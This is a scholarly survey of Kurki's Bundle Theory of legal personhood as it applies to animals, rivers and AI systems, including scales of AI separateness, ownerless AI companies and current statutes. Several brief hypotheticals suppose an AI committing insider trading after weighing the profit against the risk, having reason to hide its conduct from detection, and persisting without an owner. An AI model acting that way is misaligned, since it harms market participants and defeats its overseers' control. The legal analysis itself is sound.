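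Paweł Banaś (2021), in *Why cannot anything be a legal person?*, objects to the kind of limit that Kurki proposes. He argues that on Kurki's theory both legal persons and legal platforms ultimately depend on features that are not social, which he thinks should make a positivist suspicious. He suggests that the limits on legal personhood are pragmatic, so a law making a sip of coffee a legal person would be possible but pointless.

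In his later article, Banaś describes an alternative view, that legal institutions are artefacts that depend entirely on a community's attitudes. On this view, a community may create a legal person to help the economy, to protect something, or simply to express its stance towards an entity. The view fits the Whanganui Act well, because it explains what Parliament did without calling the result a fiction. Kurki's theory is better at explaining whom a polluter wrongs. The choice between them depends largely on whether a legal person must be someone others can wrong, which the wording of statutes cannot settle.

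### Animals

On Kurki's account, a cow could be a legal person because it is sentient. The Finnish legal scholar Wilhelm Lavonius had already argued in the 1860s that animals should count as legal subjects because they feel and have a sense of their own existence. More recently, the American scholar Cass Sunstein and a federal judge in a case about the orca Tilikum have said that animals already have rights under welfare laws. Saskia Stucki calls these simple rights, as opposed to fundamental rights.

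On the Bundle Theory, animals can also acquire incidents of personhood one at a time. Kurki's best example is the pet trust. Some American states let owners leave money in trust for a pet, and since lawyers typically regard a trust's beneficiary as a kind of owner, one could argue that the pet owns property. The pet still belongs to somebody, as Roman slaves with property did. Kurki also notes the ethical problem that pet trusts favour animals that people happen to love. These trusts exist largely for the sake of those people, so a pet can gain an important incident even if nobody intended to improve the legal status of animals.

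Eva Bernet Kempers has argued that animals could approach personhood "bottom-up" in this way. Legislators would gradually improve animals' legal position, and any formal declaration of personhood would confirm a change that had already happened. The Nonhuman Rights Project instead asks courts to declare particular animals legal persons so that they can benefit from habeas corpus. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, Kurki's *Legal Personhood and Animal Rights* (2021) criticises the organisation's notion of legal personhood and considers what an alternative could do for nonhuman rights.

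Kurki's theory helps explain his criticism. Steven Wise, whose ideas shaped the campaign, understood legal personhood as the capacity for rights. On that view, as Kurki points out in the Element, merely declaring an animal a person would achieve little, because the animal would still need actual rights. Asking for personhood also makes the request sound more drastic than it is. On the Bundle Theory, a court could protect one chimpanzee's liberty without deciding that chimpanzees can own land or sue for damages. Still, the Project has a practical reason to use the word, since habeas corpus protects "persons".

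Kurki (2024), in *A Bird's‐Eye View of Animals in the Law*, turns from the legal status animals could have to the status they have now, mainly in European law. He argues that describing them as things and property is too simple and sometimes wrong. In many countries, for example, nobody owns wild animals until someone captures them. The abstract, which the blog post *Feathers and Theory* (2024) reproduces, distinguishes two historical regimes: the Commodity Regime, which has been the rule for millennia, and a More-than-Commodity Regime. This distinction suits a theory of degrees, because the law can stop treating animals as mere goods long before it treats them as persons.

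### Animals as agents

All the changes described so far would leave animals passive. Kurki and Siemieniec (2025), in *Towards An Agency Turn in Animal Law*, challenge the assumption that they have to be. Visa Kurki and Paulina Siemieniec distinguish three standards for representing animals in decisions that affect them:

- Under the Interest Representation Standard, the people who decide consider the animals' best interests.
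- Under the Listening Standard, they also seek the animals' input, so that the animals have a voice.
- Under the Empowerment Standard, the animals themselves make decisions with legal effect.

When a couple separates and both want the dog, a court could ask only which home would be better for it, also observe which person it prefers, or treat the dog's choice as binding. These three standards closely resemble the stages in Kurki's account of childhood, where adults first decide for a child, then have to hear the child's views, and later need the child's consent.

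The last option is hard to reconcile with Kurki's definition of a legal competence, which requires the holder to intend the legal change. The dog wants to be with a particular person but does not know that ownership is at stake. Either the Empowerment Standard involves something less than a competence, and the law merely attaches consequences to what the dog does, or the definition must be looser. Loosening it would also affect Kurki's claim that active legal personhood requires some understanding of things like contracts.

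Kurki does not extend agency to the rest of nature. He leads a five-year project on agency in law, with €1.5 million from the European Research Council. In *Defining legal agency*, a University of Helsinki article about the project, he says that the New Zealand river "may be a legal person" but that human beings still act for it, as they do for a baby. This comparison is looser than his 2022 argument, in which a baby holds rights of its own and a river does not.

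Kurki also rejects the suggestion that storms are agents because the law has to respond to their effects. He says that this would make everything an agent, and that nobody can hold a storm accountable in any way that matters legally. But modern law does not hold dogs accountable either, so accountability cannot distinguish dogs from storms. The 2022 article has a better criterion, that agents have beliefs, desires and intentions. A dog that pulls towards one of its owners wants something, and a court can try to find out what. A rising river has no preference to discover, at least on the secular view of rivers that Kurki accepts.

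## How the theory treats AI systems

Kurki's work on AI is mainly about active legal personhood, because an AI system might be able to negotiate and trade even though nothing matters to it. A cow, by contrast, has interests but cannot make a contract. The 2019 chapter *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* contains most of his argument about how an AI could hold rights. The Element says less about rights but extends his analysis of AI agency from commerce to responsibility.

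### Three contexts

Both works separate three contexts in which people propose legal personhood for AI:

- In the ultimate-value context, the question is whether an AI deserves legal protection for its own sake.
- In the responsibility context, it is whether an AI should answer for the harm it causes.
- In the commercial context, it is whether an AI should be able to own property, make contracts and trade.

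Different incidents of personhood matter in each context. Protection against destruction is central to the ultimate-value context but may be irrelevant to a trading system. The contexts also overlap, since an AI that has to pay for damage must first own something. According to the Element, the reasons for granting incidents to an AI in the commercial and responsibility contexts can be intrinsic or instrumental. For example, the law could give an AI the copyright in a picture because the AI deserves recognition as the maker, or because the rule would be useful.

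Kurki illustrates the ultimate-value context with an imaginary Robot Welfare Act. People come to believe that humanoid household robots feel pain, and the legislature prohibits gratuitous cruelty to them. If the robots really matter for their own sake, they now have rights under the interest theory. But they are still not legal persons, just as animals are not legal persons under existing welfare laws. Kurki thinks they would probably become persons if nobody could own them and they had wide-ranging protections, for example if trying to shut one down counted as attempted homicide.

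Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that legal personhood would not prevent people from switching off a dangerous AI, at least under US law. Even if some future AI were a natural person, they think the law would almost always permit a reversible suspension that preserved its weights and state, though permanent deletion would be harder to justify. Their argument is compatible with the Bundle Theory, which does not require every person to have the same protections.

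### Claim-rights without sentience

The 2019 chapter focuses on "strong" AIs, which can act like a human being in the relevant respects. Kurki does not think it matters for contract law whether such a system really thinks. Its business partners only need to be able to rely on it to adjust its behaviour after signing a contract. They can then treat it as if it had beliefs and intentions, an approach philosophers call the intentional stance. Kurki claims that active legal personhood requires some understanding of things like contracts, and this clarifies that the understanding can be purely functional. A dog choosing between two owners does not have even a functional understanding of such things.

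Claim-rights are harder to attribute to an AI without sentience, because on Kurki's account they normally require a being that others can wrong. Kurki proposes that such an AI could hold them as an administrator. For example, the board members of a foundation that exists to preserve an old manuscript may not care about the manuscript, but as administrators they have an interest in nobody obstructing their work, and this interest passes to whoever replaces them. If a single AI ran the foundation, Kurki would attribute the same interest to the AI. If a newer model replaced that AI, it would lose the claim-rights it held as administrator.

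He extends this to business with the example of a property tycoon whom nobody in the Blackacre District will deal with. The tycoon therefore sets up AI Inc. to promote economic activity there, gives it money and permanently hands control of it to an AI. Elisabeth then signs a contract with AI Inc. and owes $5,000. The tycoon gains from the company's success only as much as any other local landowner, so Kurki concludes that Elisabeth owes the money to AI Inc. itself.

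If a programming error then led the AI to use the company in ways that harmed everyone, including the tycoon, the AI would no longer serve any human purpose. Kurki would still call it a legal person for as long as the law enforced its contracts, because Elisabeth could not owe the money to anyone else, and a contractual duty owed to no one would make little sense. He adds that a legal system that allowed this would probably be making a moral mistake.

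This last step weakens the contrast with rivers. The administrator argument still relied on human interests, but here Kurki attributes rights to the AI because a contract requires a creditor and there is no other candidate. A defender of Te Awa Tupua could similarly argue that polluters must owe their duties to someone. Kurki can reply that the river has human administrators and sentient beneficiaries, and that the AI, unlike the river, makes and performs contracts. The reply is reasonable, but it means that his theory does not make sentience a general condition for holding claim-rights.

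In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) oppose giving AI systems either human-like rights or a status like that of corporations. They argue that human-like rights require a consciousness that can ground personhood, which current neural networks are unlikely to have. Kurki would agree that whether an AI has moral standing does not settle whether it should have a commercial legal status. He notes that an AI could be an independent commercial actor for reasons of efficiency or risk allocation, regardless of its own value.

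### The scale and its revision

According to Kurki, the common legal question of whether a commercial AI should be treated as a tool, a representative or a legal person mixes up two issues. One is how far the AI's legal platform, its named set of rights and duties, is separate from other platforms. The other is how far the law treats the AI as an actor in its own right. In 2019 he called these dimensions separateness and independency, and acknowledged that the analysis was mostly restricted to commerce.

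Kurki revises this in the Element. He now believes the same approach can work for the active legal personhood of AI systems more generally, including their responsibility. He divides independency into one dimension for competences and one for responsibility, which gives the following scale.

| Dimension | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separateness** | Unity: the AI has no platform of its own | Partial separation: the AI controls a platform that is partly separate and that someone can revoke | Total separation: the platform is completely separate and irrevocable |
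| **Independency of competences** | Assimilation: the law treats the AI's transactions as those of its owner or operator | Dependency: someone can, for example, cancel the AI's contracts afterwards | Independency: the AI exercises its competences without anyone's control |
| **Independency of responsibility** | Assimilation: the law treats whatever the AI does as done by its owner or operator | Partial responsibility: the AI answers for harm in some cases | Full responsibility: the AI answers in virtually all cases |

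Even full responsibility allows exceptions. If someone deceives an adult into doing something harmful, the deceiver may be held responsible instead, and Kurki thinks the same could apply to an AI.

Kurki gives the example of the software that investment banks use to trade shares. To illustrate the whole scale, suppose a bank tells its trading agent not to spend more than €1 million on any purchase, but the agent agrees to buy shares for €3 million.

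- **Tool.** The bank has to pay, just as if an employee had mistyped the order, though it may be able to sue the designer. If the agent traded on inside information, any responsibility would be the bank's. This arrangement is at the lowest level on all three dimensions.
- **Representative.** The agent exceeded its authority, so the bank may not be bound by the purchase. Kurki classifies this as dependency. The law could also make the agent itself liable to the disappointed seller, but then the agent would need money of its own and so at least partial separation.
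- **Separate person.** The agent buys the shares in its own name and with its own funds. Nobody can cancel the deal, the seller can claim only against the agent, and the agent answers for any insider trading. This is the highest level on all three dimensions.

An entity can be high on one dimension and low on another, so the familiar division misleads by suggesting three points on a single line. A teenager's savings may be completely separate from her father's money even though he can control how she spends them. An AI could run a bank's subsidiary without any interference in its trades, even though the bank could close the subsidiary at any time. A legislature could also make an AI punishable without letting it own anything, much as the law treated slaves in the American South.

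"Representative" does not fit the middle of the scale perfectly. When a human agent acts within their authority, the principal is normally bound and cannot cancel the contract just because they dislike it. But a parent can veto even a sensible decision made by a child with a dependent competence. The child also acts for herself, while a representative changes someone else's legal position. The scale records part of this difference under separateness, but "dependency" covers two rather different kinds of control.

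### A company without an owner

The American legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that existing US company law may already allow the highest level of separateness. In his scheme, the founder of a limited liability company signs an agreement under which the company has no board and does whatever an AI system determines. The founder then withdraws. A uniform act allows such a company to exist without members for up to ninety days, and Bayern argues that the founder can waive this limit in advance. Kurki treats the scheme as a thought experiment and does not assess whether Bayern is right about the law.

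As long as the founder remains the owner, Kurki does not regard the AI as a legal person in the full sense. He compares its position to the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master allowed a slave to manage. The slave could trade with the fund, and the master was liable only up to its value but could take it back at any time. Kurki regards the AI-run company as an extension of its owner's legal personhood. However, he agrees with Bayern that the AI would be a legal person once the founder has irrevocably withdrawn.

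The Orthodox View would not draw this line, because the AI would have rights and duties distinct from the owner's even before the founder left. Kurki's distinction is useful because it matters greatly whether someone can shut the arrangement down. But it makes revocability very important, even though no single incident is essential in his theory.

### Compensation and punishment

Arguments for AI responsibility usually begin with the "responsibility gap", the risk that an AI causes harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. One proposal is that the AI should pay compensation itself. A self-driving car could do so only if it had a platform containing some property. Without one, a court could find the car liable, but the injured pedestrian would receive nothing. The dimensions of the scale are therefore not fully independent. Kurki also mentions alternatives that do not require changing the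 car's status, such as insurance or a public scheme that pays victims even when nobody is at fault.

A platform helps the victim only if it holds enough money. Claudio Zucca analyses AI personhood as a form of limited liability in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so owners could divide a business among many of them, each with very little capital. Many entities may also run on the same model, so one defect could make them all cause harm at once. Zucca concludes that the developer's incentives matter most, although developers now bear only a small part of the cost of such defects. Separating an AI's assets from its owner's could therefore leave victims worse off than treating the AI as a tool.

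An AI system does not always need to own property to be punished. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody might be responsible if an autonomous weapon killed civilians, partly because one cannot punish a weapon. Kurki replies that punishing an AI may make little sense as retribution but could still deter. He imagines an AI that trades shares and obtains inside information because it calculates that the profits outweigh the risk of getting caught. A higher expected penalty would change the calculation. The AI would not need to fear for itself to be deterred, because being disabled would prevent it from achieving its goals. Other possible sanctions include fines, reprogramming and "forced labour", which here means using the system for a specific purpose.

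Kurki gives three reasons why it may not be enough to build AIs that always obey the law. First, some programmers will not do it. Second, an AI can be mistaken about what the law requires. Third, a breach of contract is sometimes better for everyone, as when a hotel gives a family's room to a larger group and moves the family to a better deal across the road. It is also not always sensible to blame the programmers, who may be unable to predict what a learning system will do. They can still be liable if they deliberately build an AI that commits crimes.

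The argument shows that punishing an AI could serve a purpose, but not that it would work well. Deterrence depends on the chance of detection as well as the penalty, so an AI that weighs sanctions also has a reason to hide what it does. Disabling one copy may do little to deter a system whose goals other copies can pursue. In many cases, pressure on the company that can retrain the model would probably deter more effectively.

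### Virginia's delivery robots

Kurki considers two claims that some AI systems are already legal persons. One is that Saudi Arabia made the robot Sophia a citizen, which he quickly dismisses as a marketing stunt with no clear legal effect. The other concerns small delivery robots. Under a Virginia statute, such a robot on a pavement or crossing "shall have all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian".

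David Gunkel takes Virginia's provision on robots literally and concludes that the legislature has given them rights and responsibilities. Kurki calls this approach "Rights Deference", because it accepts whatever a statute says about who holds rights. He prefers to read the provision as an abbreviation, as Kelsen read the German rule on unreturned goods. On this reading, the legislature said that the pedestrian rules apply to the robots so that it would not have to repeat each rule. The Virginia code also gives electric bicycles "rights and privileges", and few people would conclude that a bicycle can hold a right.

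Kurki leaves open whether the robots hold rights, since settling that would require a longer discussion of theories of rights. He can still show that they are not legal persons, because they lack virtually all the incidents of legal personhood. For example, a driver who ran over one would presumably have to compensate its owner, not the robot. On the Rights-or-Duties View, by contrast, Gunkel's reading would make every delivery robot in Virginia a legal person. This is one of Kurki's best arguments for separating rights from personhood, because his conclusion holds whichever reading of the statute is correct.

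### Current law

No country or state seems to have made an AI system a legal person. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but by 2020 the Parliament saw no need to give AI legal personality. Several American states have ruled it out. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* reports that legislators in twelve states have introduced bills since 2022 that ban AI personhood, declare AI non-conscious or contain related provisions, and that four have passed, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Tennessee's governor signed its law in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). Idaho's law also excludes animals and parts of the environment from personhood, and Utah's adds weather and plants, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*.

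A pending Ohio bill shows how easily the contexts can be confused. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and prohibit them from obtaining legal personhood. Its sponsor mainly wants to stop people from escaping liability by blaming an AI, according to Route Fifty's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). Sentience belongs to the ultimate-value context and has little to do with that aim. On Kurki's scale, the sponsor wants assimilation of responsibility. A ban on personhood does not guarantee this, because if no human was at fault, the victim still needs a rule that makes someone pay.

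Argentina's government, by contrast, has proposed a "non-human corporation" that AI agents could run without shareholders. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, reports that even the most autonomous version would need a human representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at its formation. The company could hold assets and sign contracts on its own, so it would rank fairly high on separateness and competences, but not at the top of either. It was still a bill in late September 2026, when experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) called it an unprecedented leap into the void.

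### Partial capacity and pragmatic personhood

Some scholars have proposed a status between these extremes. German law recognises *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*, or partial legal capacity, for entities such as unborn children and companies still being formed, which have legal capacity only as far as particular rules provide. Under this approach, an AI system would receive only the capacities it needs to function as a "sophisticated servant", and nobody would have to explain why it lacks, for instance, the rights of a worker.

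In *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems* (2022), Diana Mocanu argues that this solution makes sense only if legal personhood is something like Kurki's bundle. If personhood were all or nothing, a partial capacity would be a contradiction. Mocanu also thinks the flexibility of the German concept supports the Bundle Theory. This is some evidence in Kurki's favour, since lawyers developed the concept for practical purposes long before his theory. A defender of the Orthodox View could still reply that a company in formation has the capacity for fewer rights.

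Mocanu then proposes replacing the bundle with a gradient, arguing that a bundle suggests a random collection of items and that it is unclear how many can be removed before it stops being a bundle. But a gradient has no obvious threshold either, and Kurki already describes personhood as a matter of degree. A single gradient would also hide the difference between an AI with a separate fund and an AI with independent competences. Mocanu's comparison with colours, which a screen mixes from red, green and blue, is better because it allows for several dimensions, as Kurki's later scale does.

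Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, also treat personhood as a bundle and acknowledge the resemblance to Kurki's 2019 book. They put more emphasis than Kurki on how freely a society can rearrange the bundle, and they reject the search for properties an entity must have to be a person. One of their examples is an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it causes harm, there may be nobody to sue. Maritime law solved a similar problem by letting claimants sue a ship itself and have a court sell it to pay them. The law could do the same with the AI's capital or software.

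Kurki might well agree about the ownerless AI, which resembles AI Inc. The ship is a less helpful precedent for making the AI a person, because a ship makes no decisions and nobody expects to deter it. Claimants need an identifiable set of assets, which a legal platform can provide. The disagreement is clearer when Leibo and colleagues suggest that a community could owe duties to an AI "elder" that has preserved its language and history for generations, much as Māori have duties to the Whanganui River. For Kurki, the community could have duties concerning such an AI, but the AI's social role alone would not make it something people can wrong.

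### AI in Kurki's current research

Kurki's current project at Helsinki, LEGACY, studies AI as part of a wider inquiry into legal agency. The University of Helsinki's *Changes in the legal understanding of agency* defines legal agency as the capacity to bear responsibility and perform legally valid acts, which are the two incidents of active legal personhood. *Rethinking legal agency and challenging norms*, the European Union's description of the project on CORDIS, lists three questions: how the liberal idea of the agent as a highly rational human individual came to dominate the law, what now challenges that idea, and what theory could best explain how agency is changing. One part of the project examines AI systems together with groups.

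In the University of Helsinki article on the project, Kurki says that the research on AI is about responsibility and whether an AI could one day be a fully fledged legal representative that makes agreements on someone's behalf, not about whether AI should have self-determination. He also asks whether the law should let an AI act as an independent agent on the stock exchange. These questions continue the commercial analysis of 2019, but a general theory of agency also has to cover children, people with disabilities and animals.

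Kurki applied a functional standard to AI. If understanding a contract only means reliably adjusting one's behaviour to it, a capable AI agent could meet the standard better than some people with severe cognitive disabilities. Yet the UN disability convention requires states to recognise the legal capacity of those people, and nothing comparable exists for AI. A theory that covers both would need a reason for giving people legal competences that doesn't depend on how well they can use them.
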